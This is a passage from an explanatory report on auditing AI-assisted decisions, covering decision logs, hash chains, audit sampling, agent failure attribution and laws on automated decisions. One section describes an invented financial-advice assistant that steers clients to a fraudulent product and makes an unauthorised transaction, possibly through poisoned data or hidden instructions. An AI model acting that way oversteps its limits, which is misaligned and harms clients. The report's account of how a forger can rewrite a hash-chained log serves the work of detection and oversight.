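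The conventions require less than an overseer would want. They require the agent's name and version only when these are available, and a company has to opt in to record the model's instructions and the messages it received. With the default settings, the retailer's trace could show that the service agent made a model call of 900 tokens (the word fragments that models process) but not what the customer had written.

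The field names are also still changing. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that OpenTelemetry moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, where they were still marked "Development" and had no official release as of 21 August. According to the database vendor Greptime (2026), version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider, and later versions added conventions for tool definitions, document retrieval and whole workflows. OpenTelemetry advises makers of existing logging tools not to switch versions by default. This avoids breaking customers' systems, but two tools at the same retailer may label the same fact differently for years. An auditor who searches only for the new name will miss records that use the old one and may not realise it.

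### Detecting later changes with a hash chain

The manager's employer controls the log, and it may one day want the log to show something else. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. A hash function turns any piece of data into a short code, its hash, in such a way that the same data always gives the same hash and almost any change gives a different one. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also depends on the hash before it:

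h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

Here H is the hash function, h(i) is the hash stored with entry i, and h(0) is a fixed starting value. Ojewale and colleagues use SHA-256, a standard function whose hashes are usually written as 64 characters. A toy function is enough to show how the chain works. It multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the new entry as a number, divides the sum by 997 and keeps the remainder. The example starts from h(0) = 0 and uses prices in hundredths, so 10.40 becomes 1040.

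| Entry | Number | Calculation | Hash (remainder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Recommended price 10.40 | 1040 | 31 × 0 + 1040 = 1,040 | 43 |
| 2. Approved price 10.40 | 1040 | 31 × 43 + 1040 = 2,373 | 379 |
| 3. Jars sold 960 | 960 | 31 × 379 + 960 = 12,709 | 745 |

Suppose someone at the retailer later changes entry 1 to 10.10, so that the manager seems to have raised the price herself. An auditor who recalculates the hash for entry 1 gets 13, but the recorded hash is 43. If the forger also replaces 43 with 13, the hash for entry 2 should be 446, but the recorded hash is 379. Each correction moves the mismatch to the next entry.

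But a forger can recalculate all the hashes. With the false first entry, they become 13, 446 and 828, and the chain is still consistent. This also works with SHA-256, since the function is public and a computer can recalculate a long chain quickly. The only protection is to give the last hash, 745, to someone outside the retailer's control before the forgery. The auditor can then compare 745 with 828 and see that something in the log has changed. The outsider could be an audit firm or a timestamping service, and it learns nothing about coffee prices from the number 745.

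Without an outside copy of the hash, auditors can't confirm that a plain chain is intact by replaying it. A forger can rewrite the whole chain, as above, or delete the last entry, which leaves the valid shorter chain of 43 and 379. Ojewale and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has altered or shortened the trail. Their paper does suggest outside timestamping and digital signatures as stronger options, and a company that wants outsiders to trust its log should treat at least one of them as essential. The schedule also matters, because if the retailer sends its latest hash every midnight, it can still rewrite the afternoon's entries at six in the evening without anyone noticing.

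A chain can't reveal that an entry was false from the start or that an entry was never made. If a software fault had recorded the recommendation as 10.10, the hashes would be 13, 446 and 828, the outsider would receive 828, and every later check would succeed. If the software had never logged the manager's approval, the chain would hold only the recommendation and the sales, with hashes of 43 and 299, and it would also be valid.

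A log can contain false inputs even if nobody lied. Solozobov points out that a log faithfully records the data a system received, even if the data were wrong. In his example, a payment that deserves a risk score of 0.85 gets 0.62 because the customer's history is out of date, so nobody reviews the payment. Its log is complete and intact, and looks just like the log of a harmless payment.

To find missing and false entries, an overseer has to compare the log with records from a different system. The shelf labels, for example, have their own history of price changes. If they changed 17,000 times in a day and the log has 16,940 price decisions, 60 changes need an explanation. The same kind of comparison would expose the false entry of 10.10 if the screen's own records showed that the manager had seen 10.40. This works only if the same fault or person hasn't affected both records.

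### Volume, privacy and trade secrets

For pricing, storage is a small problem. If each entry takes up two kilobytes, a company making 17,000 pricing decisions a day, like the fashion platform described earlier, would fill about 12 gigabytes a year, which fits on a phone. Agents produce far more data because the record of each step may contain a whole conversation, and Ojewale and colleagues expect some systems to generate millions of records. At that volume, reading the records is a bigger problem than storing them. Greptime reports that an earlier OpenTelemetry approach logged a separate event for every message, so long conversations produced a flood of detail that was painful to search. Logging can also slow a system down, the only drawback Yu lists for his audit pattern. Companies also have to decide what to do when logging fails. The retailer, for example, can stop paying refunds until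 logging works again or keep paying them without a record.

Companies can save effort by keeping different amounts of detail for different decisions. Solozobov describes three tiers. A lightweight record has only the required fields, a sampled record adds a shortened account of the context and logic, and a full record has all six groups. Suppose the retailer makes 17,000 decisions a day and keeps full records for a random 1%, which is 170 a day or 5,100 in a 30-day month. That is enough to estimate how often managers leave the default price unchanged, with a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. But if a customer or a court asks about a particular jar of coffee, there is a 99% chance that the full record doesn't exist.

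The retailer can improve on random sampling by also keeping full records of unusual decisions, such as overrides and large price rises, but it still has to continue the random sample. If it kept full records only of overrides, nobody could compare how long managers spent on the prices they changed and the prices they accepted. With agents, the timing of the choice also matters. OpenTelemetry lists fields that may matter for choosing which steps to keep and that should be available when a step begins, including the type of operation and the model. At that point, nobody knows whether the step will end in a refund of 20.80 or 2,080, so a company that wants every large refund in its log has to postpone the choice until the step is over.

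The coffee entry contains no customer data, but it shows that the manager spent six seconds on a price. Her employer could use 300 such entries a day to monitor her work. Ojewale and colleagues warn against using audit trails to justify surveillance of workers, and they recommend logging who views the trails. The customer-service agent's traces are even more sensitive because they may contain names, addresses and complaints about an allergic reaction. Ojewale and colleagues advise companies to prefer metadata to raw text and to remove or summarise personal details.

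European data protection law limits how long companies may keep personal data and lets people demand its deletion in some circumstances, while other laws require companies to keep certain logs. A hash chain makes deletion difficult, because removing a complaint from the middle of the chain looks the same as tampering. The usual solution is to keep the complaint in a separate, restricted store and put only its hash in the chain. The retailer can then delete the text and leave the chain intact. The hash alone may still reveal personal data. Someone who suspects that it stands for a particular phone number can hash that number and compare the two, or try every possible number. The retailer can prevent this by adding a long random value to the text before hashing it, and deleting that value along with the text.

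Trade secrets cause similar problems between companies. The supplier of the recommender may refuse to hand over its training records, and the retailer won't want competitors to see its list of options with predicted profits. Ojewale and colleagues propose that each company publish a signed pointer to an entry in its private log, with a few harmless details such as the version number and the hashes of the files concerned. When the supplier releases version 4.1, it could give the retailer a pointer to its test results, along with their hash. If a regulator obtains those results a year later, it can check them against the hash to confirm that the supplier didn't rewrite them after the complaints began. Until then, the retailer can't confirm that the file contains test results.

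## Auditing decisions from inside the company

An internal auditor works for the company but usually reports to the board rather than to the managers whose work she checks. She can read decision logs, question the head of pricing and ask an engineer to run the recommender again. Outsiders can do none of this without the company's help and often have to rely on methods such as test shoppers. The auditor at the retailer wants to know whether it kept the promise not to raise prices on staples by more than 3% a month, and whether and how the software contributed to any breach.

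### From a question to a report

The audit starts with a question narrow enough to answer, such as "How many price changes for staples in September put the price more than 3% above August's, and how often had the manager accepted the recommended price?" A question like "Is our pricing AI under control?" is too vague because it doesn't specify the products, the dates or what counts as a breach. The auditor should settle these before she looks at any data, because it is easy to decide afterwards that an awkward case doesn't count.

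Next she needs a complete list of price changes to sample from. The decision log may have gaps, so she numbers the changes in the shelf labels' history and uses a random number generator to pick 300. If the pricing team picked them, she couldn't generalise from the result.

The auditor then reconstructs each decision from the inputs, the software versions, the settings in force and what the manager saw and did. Suppose the labels reveal nine breaches, but only seven have a log entry, and in five of those the manager accepted the recommended price. The share of breaches that began as recommendations is then between five and seven out of nine. The auditor shouldn't leave out the two unlogged breaches and report five out of seven, because whatever stopped the logging may also have affected the prices.

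Running a decision again tests both the log and the software. If the auditor feeds the stored inputs for coffee into recommender 4.1, she should get 10.40. If she gets something else, the log is incomplete or the software has changed. The audit trail doesn't show whether the unapproved overnight update affected this price, but she can find out by running version 4.0 on the same inputs. If version 4.0 also recommends 10.40, the update made no difference to this price. A third run with the warning limit back at 3% would confirm that a warning should have appeared, though not that the manager would have heeded it.

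To compare the decisions with policy, the auditor needs the policy that was in force when each decision was made. The 4% rise in the price of coffee breached policy in September, but the waiver would have allowed it in August. Some cases need judgment, such as whether flavoured coffee is a staple. Two auditors can judge those cases separately and see how often they disagree.

Her report should state how many decisions she checked, how she chose them and how many she couldn't reconstruct. Nine breaches in 300 is 3%, but with a sample that size the true rate could plausibly be from 1.4% to 5.6%. The report should also say who will fix the warning limit and by when.

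### What 300 clean decisions prove

Suppose instead that the auditor had found no breaches. If the true breach rate is p, the chance that n randomly chosen decisions contain no breaches is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a breach rate of 1% and a sample of 300, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. Because a clean sample would be so unlikely if the rate were 1% or more, auditors say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. This upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the sample size.

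One per cent sounds small, but at a million decisions a day it still allows 10,000 errors every day.

| Random decisions checked, all correct | Error rate is below (95% confidence) | Errors a day this allows, out of a million |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

The limit on the error rate depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the number of decisions the company makes, provided the sample is a small part of them. This makes auditing a huge system practical, but lowering the limit tenfold means checking ten times as many decisions. The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every error she sees. If she misses half of them, finding no errors in a sample of 300 only shows that the error rate is below about 2%.

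Random samples often miss rare, costly mistakes. Suppose the customer-service agent grants 200,000 refunds a month and only 20 of them exceed 1,000. A random sample of 300 has about a 3% chance of including any of those 20. The auditor should check all 20 and use the other 280 checks for a random sample of the rest. She might also target price rises just below the warning limit, decisions made soon after an update, and products whose waivers have expired.

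She has to keep the two groups of refunds separate when she calculates the error rate. Suppose 5 of the 20 large refunds and 2 of the 280 others were wrong. Pooling the groups gives 7 errors in 300, or 2.3%, which is far too high because she deliberately oversampled large refunds. The 2 errors in 280 suggest about 1,430 errors among the 199,980 smaller refunds, so the overall rate is about 0.7%. If each small error cost 15 and each large one 1,500, the small errors cost the company about 21,000 in total and the large ones 7,500, so an auditor who examined only large refunds would have missed most of the loss.

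### Why a second run may give a different answer

Rerunning an AI system to audit a decision is informative only if the auditor can recreate the original conditions. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) lists obstacles to this, including changing document stores, provider updates, hidden switching between models and randomness in the model's output.

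The randomness comes from how language models produce each token. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random, with more probable tokens picked more often. A setting called temperature controls how much chance matters. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token, but tiny rounding differences between runs can still change which token that is when the probabilities are close.

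| What may have changed | What the company has to keep |
|---|---|
| Data | Copies of the figures and documents the system read, and every reply it got from a tool |
| Model | The model itself, or a contract that obliges the supplier to keep old versions available |
| Surrounding software | The code, prompts, settings and rules for choosing between models |
| Random choices | The temperature, the random seed if the supplier reveals it, and the original output word for word |

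Some of this evidence disappears quickly. Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise investigators to collect the most short-lived evidence first, and they note that systems rarely save the full text a model was given when it produced an answer. They also say that no one outside the provider yet has a reliable way to prove which model version produced an answer. If the retailer's supplier replaces a model without changing its name, even a careful log may list the wrong version.

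When rerunning an agent's decision, the auditor should disconnect the real tools and feed in the recorded tool replies instead. Otherwise the agent could pay the customer another 20.80.

An agent can answer the same complaint differently each time, so an auditor learns little from one rerun. Suppose the auditor presents the complaint 20 times, and the agent grants the refund 14 times and refuses it 6 times. The original customer, who got a refund, was partly lucky, and the auditor couldn't have learned this from the log. Even if all 20 answers were the same, the agent might still answer differently in up to 14% of runs, at 95% confidence.

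Reruns are most useful when the auditor changes one thing at a time. *CARE* (2026), a paper about customer-service agents in commercial use, describes replays that separately vary the model, the written procedures together with the prompt, and the tools. Its method keeps the label "unknown" when a replay can't isolate a cause. An auditor should also be willing to write "unknown" in her report, though managers will press her to name a cause.

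### Questions of fact that a log can settle

Replaying a decision doesn't help answer a question that depends on something nobody recorded. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) proposes a test for whether a log can settle a yes-or-no question about particular events. The log must sort the events into the legal categories the question uses, which Janssen calls typing. It must also record the relation at issue, such as whether one piece of information came from another or whether someone's authority was still valid.

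He applies the test to four questions, starting each time from a log that records only each action, its time and whether the system permitted it.

| Question | What the bare log shows | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Did protected data leave the company's control? | Something went out | The kind of data, and whether the channel led outside |
| Could a person have intervened? | The action happened | Who had the authority to stop it, and how long they had |
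| Did an information barrier hold? | One agent read a file and another sent a message | Whether the message drew on the file, and which side of the barrier each was on |
| Was an agent's authority valid? | The agent used it | When someone granted, limited or withdrew it |

His main example is an information barrier in a financial firm that has two agents. Agent A can read a "deal room" of confidential documents that could move share prices, and agent B can send messages to the trading desk. Both actions are allowed. The firm breaks the rules only if information from the deal room reaches the traders through B's message. A control that checks one action at a time will approve both steps. A tamper-proof log of both steps won't help either, because it doesn't record the path from the file to the message. If the log linked each message to its sources and labelled the deal room and the trading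 desk, an auditor could in principle follow the path.

Even then, she could follow it only where the software records it. Janssen accepts that a summary may destroy the link to its sources, and that a person can read something on one screen and enter it in another. He claims only that typing and relations are necessary, and a log with both can still be false or incomplete.

The coffee entry from the previous section fails his test on the question about the promise. It contains last month's price, which is the relation, but doesn't label coffee as a staple. The auditor can fix this with a separate list of staples if someone kept the September version. The category doesn't have to be in the log, as long as she can reliably attach it later.

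The criterion follows almost by definition, since nobody can read a fact from a record that lacks it. It is most useful as a checklist for people designing a log, who would otherwise tend to record whatever the software makes easy to record. It is little help in judging the AI's influence, because a log that meets it still doesn't show what the company would have decided without the AI.

Janssen plans to test whether the criterion matters in practice. Three panels of experts would receive the same cases. The first would get a bare log, the second a log that also links information to its sources, and the third a log with both links and legal categories. If the first panel did as well as the third on questions about relations, he would count the criterion as false or trivial. He has reported no results.

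### Finding the faulty step in an agent's run

When a run by several agents fails, the auditor has to work out which agent went wrong and where. Reading the traces by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to get language models to do it. Zhang, Yin and colleagues collected 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems for *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). An algorithm had assembled most of the systems, each for a single task, and one was a mature system built by hand. The agents were trying to answer questions that required web searches, files and calculations.

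Three experts marked the decisive error in each run, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. This took them 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their initial answers. The researchers then gave the runs to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. Their best method for finding the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time. The best method for finding the exact step was right only 14.2% of the time, compared with about 12% for random guessing.

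Results improved greatly in 2026, partly because the models improved. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used plain prompts with newer models, including Anthropic's Opus 5. Other researchers built methods that trace how information and errors pass between steps. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has the highest step accuracy in the table below on the original 184 failures. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) also tested much longer runs. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) withheld the correct answer to the original question, because an auditor may not have it.

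| Test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best methods of 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Zheng and colleagues, Opus 5, assembled teams | 66.7% | 50.8% |
| Zheng and colleagues, Opus 5, hand-built system | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| Liao and colleagues, assembled teams | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Liao and colleagues, hand-built system | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Luo and colleagues, correct answers supplied | 69.6% | 46.2% |
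| Deng and colleagues | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Luo and colleagues, runs averaging 156 steps | 52% | 22–24% |

On the hand-built system, the large commercial models found the right step in 25% to 39% of cases, and the small ones in 0% to 11%. Zheng and colleagues understate this gap when they describe the commercial models as only modestly better. But the percentages are consistent with a test set of only 28 hand-built runs, so a single run moves the score by 3.6 points.

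Much higher scores exist, but they come from artificial failures. To build a larger collection called Who&When Pro, researchers inserted an error into each of a set of successful runs. They kept only the errors that turned success into failure, which produced 12,326 failed runs with a known cause, according to *ReCast* (2026). *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a method that found the exact step 90.9% of the time on the text runs in this collection, but only 27.1% of the time on failures that agents had produced by themselves.

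Inserted errors may look different from real ones. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports that Who&When Pro contains cues that reveal the answer. Similarly, when Duan and colleagues hid the meaningful words in each step, their method still found the inserted error 86.8% of the time, so it can't have depended much on understanding what went wrong. An auditor choosing a diagnostic tool should ask for its accuracy on natural failures.

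Even on natural failures, the tool is "right" when it agrees with the experts, and experts can use different rules for assigning blame. Suppose the retailer's fraud-check agent misreads a risk score, and the service agent, whose instructions tell it to check the score, pays without checking. Zhang and colleagues would blame the fraud-check agent, because its mistake came first. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, would blame the service agent, because the system could still have recovered until that agent skipped its check. The retailer should choose its rule before the audit, especially if the two agents come from different suppliers.

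An auditor can use a tool that finds the right step half the time to choose where to start reading, but shouldn't rely on it to decide who pays for the damage. The tools may be more reliable for finding patterns across many failures. Even in 2025, all three methods that Zhang and colleagues tested correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures in the hand-built system. All these tests begin with a known failure, however. Nobody would submit the coffee price to such a tool, because it didn't look like a failure.

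### Outputs, logs or the model itself

How much an auditor can establish depends heavily on what she can access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate this with an invented financial advice firm that uses an outside supplier's AI assistant. The assistant begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. The cause could be corrupted training data, a false document among those the assistant consults, hidden instructions in a message, a model update or a weak check on transactions.

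| Access | Who typically has it | What they can establish | What they can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | A regulator or outside investigator | What the assistant told clients, and how it responds to test questions now | Which part failed, except as a low-confidence inference |
| Logs, prompts, documents and settings | The firm that uses the assistant | The order of events, and whether a false document or hidden instruction came before the bad advice | Whether the fault lies in the model's training |
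| The model and its training data | The supplier | Whether particular training data contributed, and what changed between versions | What the firm's own documents and prompts contained, unless the firm shares them |

Chen and colleagues collected 220 failures from three agent systems and recorded everything the agents received as well as what they produced. With the full record, the better of two methods they tested this way found the responsible agent in 66% of cases and the exact step in 30%. Without the inputs and the information about how the system was set up, these figures fell to 54% and 17%. Being able to rerun the system raised step accuracy only from 30% to 33%. They also reexamined the 184 failures from 2025, whose logs contain only outputs, and judged that developers couldn't reliably assign blame in at least 21% of them.

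So an auditor who has to bargain for access should probably ask for complete inputs before she asks for a working copy of the system. But this evidence is about finding faults, and she needs to run the system to find out what it would have done with a different forecast.

An outside organisation may have deeper access to an AI system than the company's own auditor. The retailer's auditor can open its logs, but the recommender's supplier has the model. Reid and colleagues distinguish between systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems whose agents belong to several organisations with agreed rules, and open environments where nobody is in charge. The auditor can insist on evidence only in the first kind. In the second, her access to evidence depends on the agreement, so the time to ask for audit rights is before anyone signs it.

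### New York's compulsory audits

Companies can decide not to audit their AI, or to keep the results private. New York City tried to remove that choice for hiring software with Local Law 144, which it began to enforce in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

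The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and still comply.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not use such tools, and the city's rules cover a tool only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or overrules a human conclusion. An employer that says its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several can conclude that it doesn't need an audit.

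Under the rules, therefore, whether an employer needs an audit depends on how much the tool influences decisions, and the employer is the first to judge that. As the pricing manager's case shows, a person who weighs a recommendation against other things may not know how much it influenced her. Employers also have an obvious reason to understate the influence, and an outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer was exempt or ignored the law.

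Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and concluded that the law had not created an effective auditing system. Auditors struggled to get data, and people disagreed about who counted as an independent auditor.

Enforcement was weak as well, according to the New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints and had received only two about hiring tools. Three-quarters of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's helpline didn't reach the department. Candidates would rarely know enough to complain anyway, since an employer that breaks the law may never tell them about the tool. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential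 cases among the same companies.

These studies are good evidence that this law, with these exemptions and this enforcement, produced few public audits. They don't establish whether the audits made hiring fairer. Testing that would require comparing how hiring changed at employers after an audit with how it changed at similar employers that had none. A stricter law could at least require every employer that uses a hiring tool to register it, including those that claim an exemption. The city could then draw a random sample from that list.

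## What the law requires companies to record and disclose

Like New York's hiring law, several broader laws on automated decisions apply only if the software has enough influence on the decision. Below that threshold, they don't require the company to record or explain anything. The thresholds differ, so a decision can be covered by one law but not another.

These laws mostly protect individuals, so it helps to add a second test case to that of the manager who approves 10.40 for a jar of coffee. Suppose the retailer also offers a store credit card. A clerk opens an application, sees a low score that an outside credit agency's software calculated, reads the applicant's payslips and refuses the card.

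### How much influence counts

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. Read literally, this right doesn't cover the store card decision, because a clerk made it. The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed that gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also pointed out that its customers made the actual decisions.

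The Court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that "decision" is broad enough to include a calculation of someone's creditworthiness, and that software alone produced the score. It also found that the score affected OQ significantly, because banks refused almost every applicant whose score was too low. Such scoring is therefore unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. The person can also demand information about the logic behind the score.

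The Court didn't say what counts as "strongly". It relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave (Verfassungsblog, 2023), which is weaker evidence of the scores' influence than it seems. Suppose a bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with low scores. If its staff would have refused 90 of them without seeing the scores, because of low incomes or existing debts, the scores changed only seven decisions. At another bank with the same 97 refusals, the scores might have changed 60. The Court's test would probably treat both banks alike. Its advantage is that a regulator can count refusals in a bank's records. To find out how many decisions the scores changed, the regulator would have to estimate what staff would have decided without them.

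If the manager accepts nearly every recommended price, the retailer draws strongly on the recommender. The GDPR still doesn't apply, because the coffee costs the same for everyone and the recommender uses no personal data. The store card refusal would probably count as an automated decision if this retailer nearly always refuses applicants with low scores, even though the clerk also reads payslips.

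California's threshold for regulating automated decision-making technology depends on what the human does. The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with them, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency. The regulations cover technology that processes personal information and replaces, or "substantially replaces", human decision-making. According to the National Law Review, "substantially replaces" means using the output to make a decision without human involvement. Under the definition quoted by Faegre Drinker, human involvement means that a person must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

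An earlier version, the California Privacy Protection Agency's *CPPA Draft Risk Assessment and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations*, would have covered many more decisions because it included technology that "substantially facilitates" human decisions, for example by producing a score that a person uses as a key factor. The final definition is mostly limited to decisions that AI makes and those that people approve as a formality. The agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* attributes the changes to public comments and further consideration. The agency also removed language about evaluating the need for human involvement from the rules on the risk assessments that companies have to write.

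The clerk's decision falls outside the final rules if she understands the score, analyses it with the payslips and is free to overrule it. This is true even if she would have granted the card without the score. The manager's six-second approval might fail the requirement to review and analyse, but the rules don't cover it because the coffee price involves no personal information and setting it isn't a "significant decision". PYMNTS lists significant decisions as those about financial or lending services, housing, education, employment and healthcare.

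A company can avoid California's rules by adding a human reviewer. This may benefit applicants if she reviews their cases properly, but these rules then don't require the company to tell anyone how much the score affects her decisions.

Colorado's threshold comes closest to a test of influence. Governor Jared Polis signed the law on 14 May 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *Colorado Enacts New ADMT Law Replacing Colorado AI Act* (2026). It replaces a 2024 act that never took effect and drops that act's impact assessments and its duty of reasonable care to prevent discrimination (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted in May that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay it.

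The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies when an output "materially influences" a consequential decision about a person. The output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying", or otherwise meaningfully altering how someone makes the decision.

The second requirement can be read in two ways. On a strict reading, the score affected the outcome only if the clerk would otherwise have granted the card. On a looser reading, it is enough that the score changed how she went about deciding. The strict reading treats influence as a changed outcome, but it would be nearly unworkable, because the retailer would have to know what the clerk would have done without the score to tell whether it owed the applicant a notice. The list of verbs also supports the looser reading,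 since a system can rank or score people without changing any particular result. Colorado's attorney general may settle the question with rules that include presumptions, examples and "objective indicators".

Colorado's law, unlike California's, still applies to a decision when a human reviews it carefully. A person can request human review after an adverse outcome, to the extent that it is "commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be trained, consider the underlying evidence and not default to the system's output.

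| Law | What brings a decision within it | The manager approves 10.40 | The clerk refuses a store card |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR after the SCHUFA ruling | An automated score about a person, on which the decision-maker draws strongly | Outside, because the recommender uses no personal data | Probably inside, if low scores nearly always lead to refusal |
| California | Software makes a listed type of decision without real human involvement | Outside, because there is no personal information and shop prices aren't listed | Outside, if the clerk analyses the application and can overrule the score |
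| Colorado | An output is more than a trivial factor in a listed type of decision and affects the outcome | Outside, for the same reasons | Inside, at least on the looser reading |

None of these laws covers the coffee price, however much the recommender influences it. Colorado's list consists of education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, healthcare and essential government services. It excludes marketing and product recommendations, and a price that differs between customers counts only if it is likely to restrict someone's access to one of the listed services. The retailer would therefore have no duties under this law even if AI set every price in its shops.

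### What companies have to keep, and for how long

Colorado requires a company that uses a covered system to keep records for at least three years after each decision. The records must be those "reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance", which may include version identifiers and changelogs, but the bill doesn't specify what a decision log must contain. Version identifiers and changelogs would help an auditor discover an overnight update, but they wouldn't show what score the clerk saw or whether she followed it. The retailer would probably have to keep more anyway, because it has to describe the system's role to each person who suffers an adverse outcome.

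The EU's AI Act has more detailed rules about logs, but they apply only to systems that it classifies as high-risk. These include systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals, except those that detect fraud, and systems that assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. The list doesn't include car insurance, ordinary shelf prices, demand forecasts or marketing. The credit agency's score for the store card is therefore high-risk, while the forecaster and the price recommender are not.

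| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can automatically record events throughout its life |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell people when the system makes or assists decisions about them |
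| 86 | Deployer | Explain to an adversely affected person, on request, the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements |

Article 12 describes the purposes of logging in general terms, such as identifying risks and monitoring how the system operates. It sets a minimum list of fields only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Those systems' logs must identify the people who verified each match. Article 12 has no similar requirement for credit scores, so a log could apparently comply without recording what the clerk did after she saw the score.

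The six-month minimum is also short. If the retailer refuses an applicant in January and she complains in August, it may already have deleted the automatic logs, unless another law requires it to keep them longer. A company that wants to defend its decisions in court has good reason to keep more than the minimum.

A system on the Act's high-risk list can be exempt from that classification if it poses no significant risk of harm, including because it doesn't materially influence decisions. A tool that only sorts applications into folders might qualify. The provider makes this assessment itself and has to document it. Systems that profile people can't use the exemption, so the credit-scoring system doesn't qualify.

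The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments to the AI Act, in force since 27 July, postpone its high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. As of December 2026, the logging rules in Articles 12, 19 and 26 therefore don't yet apply to a bank's credit-scoring system, though the GDPR already applies to its scores.

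Technical standards are supposed to fill in what the Act leaves open. ISO/IEC 24970 covers logging by AI systems, and prEN 18229-1, a draft European standard, covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Following a standard is usually voluntary, but it gives a provider a recognised way to argue that its logs are adequate. Overseers interested in influence need logs that connect each output with what the human did next, so it matters whether such standards require this.

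### Naming the person or the algorithm

Under MiFID II, a set of EU rules that has applied since 2018, securities firms must identify the person or algorithm responsible for a trade. A firm reports each trade to its regulator by the end of the next working day. A technical standard, Delegated Regulation 2017/590, sets out the fields in the report, two of which concern responsibility.

| Field | What the firm enters | The equivalent for the coffee |
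|---|---|---|
| 57, investment decision within firm | A code for the person or algorithm that decided to buy or sell | Who or what chose 10.40 |
| 59, execution within firm | A code for the person or algorithm that determined how to carry out the trade, such as where to send the order | Who or what sent 10.40 to the shelf labels |

The firm fills in field 57 only when it trades for itself or has discretion over a client's money. Each algorithm's identifier must be unique to that set of code or trading strategy, and the firm must use it consistently and never reassign it to another algorithm. If prices move unusually, a regulator can search for all the reported trades that a firm attributes to one algorithm.

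Each field holds only one code. When a person and an algorithm both help carry out a trade, the firm enters whichever was primarily responsible, using criteria it set in advance. When several people share an investment decision, the firm enters the person primarily responsible.

A retailer could easily copy this by adding a code to every price in its files, but it would be harder to decide whom the code should identify. If it identifies whoever acted last, it will list the manager for every price she approves, which the price file already shows. If it identifies whoever first proposed the final figure, it will list the recommender for the 10.40 price, but it will list the manager for any price she changes, even if the recommendation influenced her. The forecaster would not be listed in either case.

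A retail version would be more useful if it allowed several codes for each price, one for the person and one for every AI system whose output fed into the decision. An internal auditor could then find all the prices the forecaster might have affected and randomly sample them, though the codes still wouldn't measure the forecaster's influence. No retail regulator collects a report on each price, so the main user would probably be the retailer's own auditor.

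### Notices about prices

Lawmakers who want to make AI pricing visible have tended to start by requiring disclosure to customers. New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, in force since November 2025, applies when a business uses an algorithm and a consumer's personal data to set that consumer's price. With some exceptions, the business must display a notice near the price that reads, "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." In 2026, Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey also passed laws on the subject, and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, published a nonbinding draft statement on 19 August.

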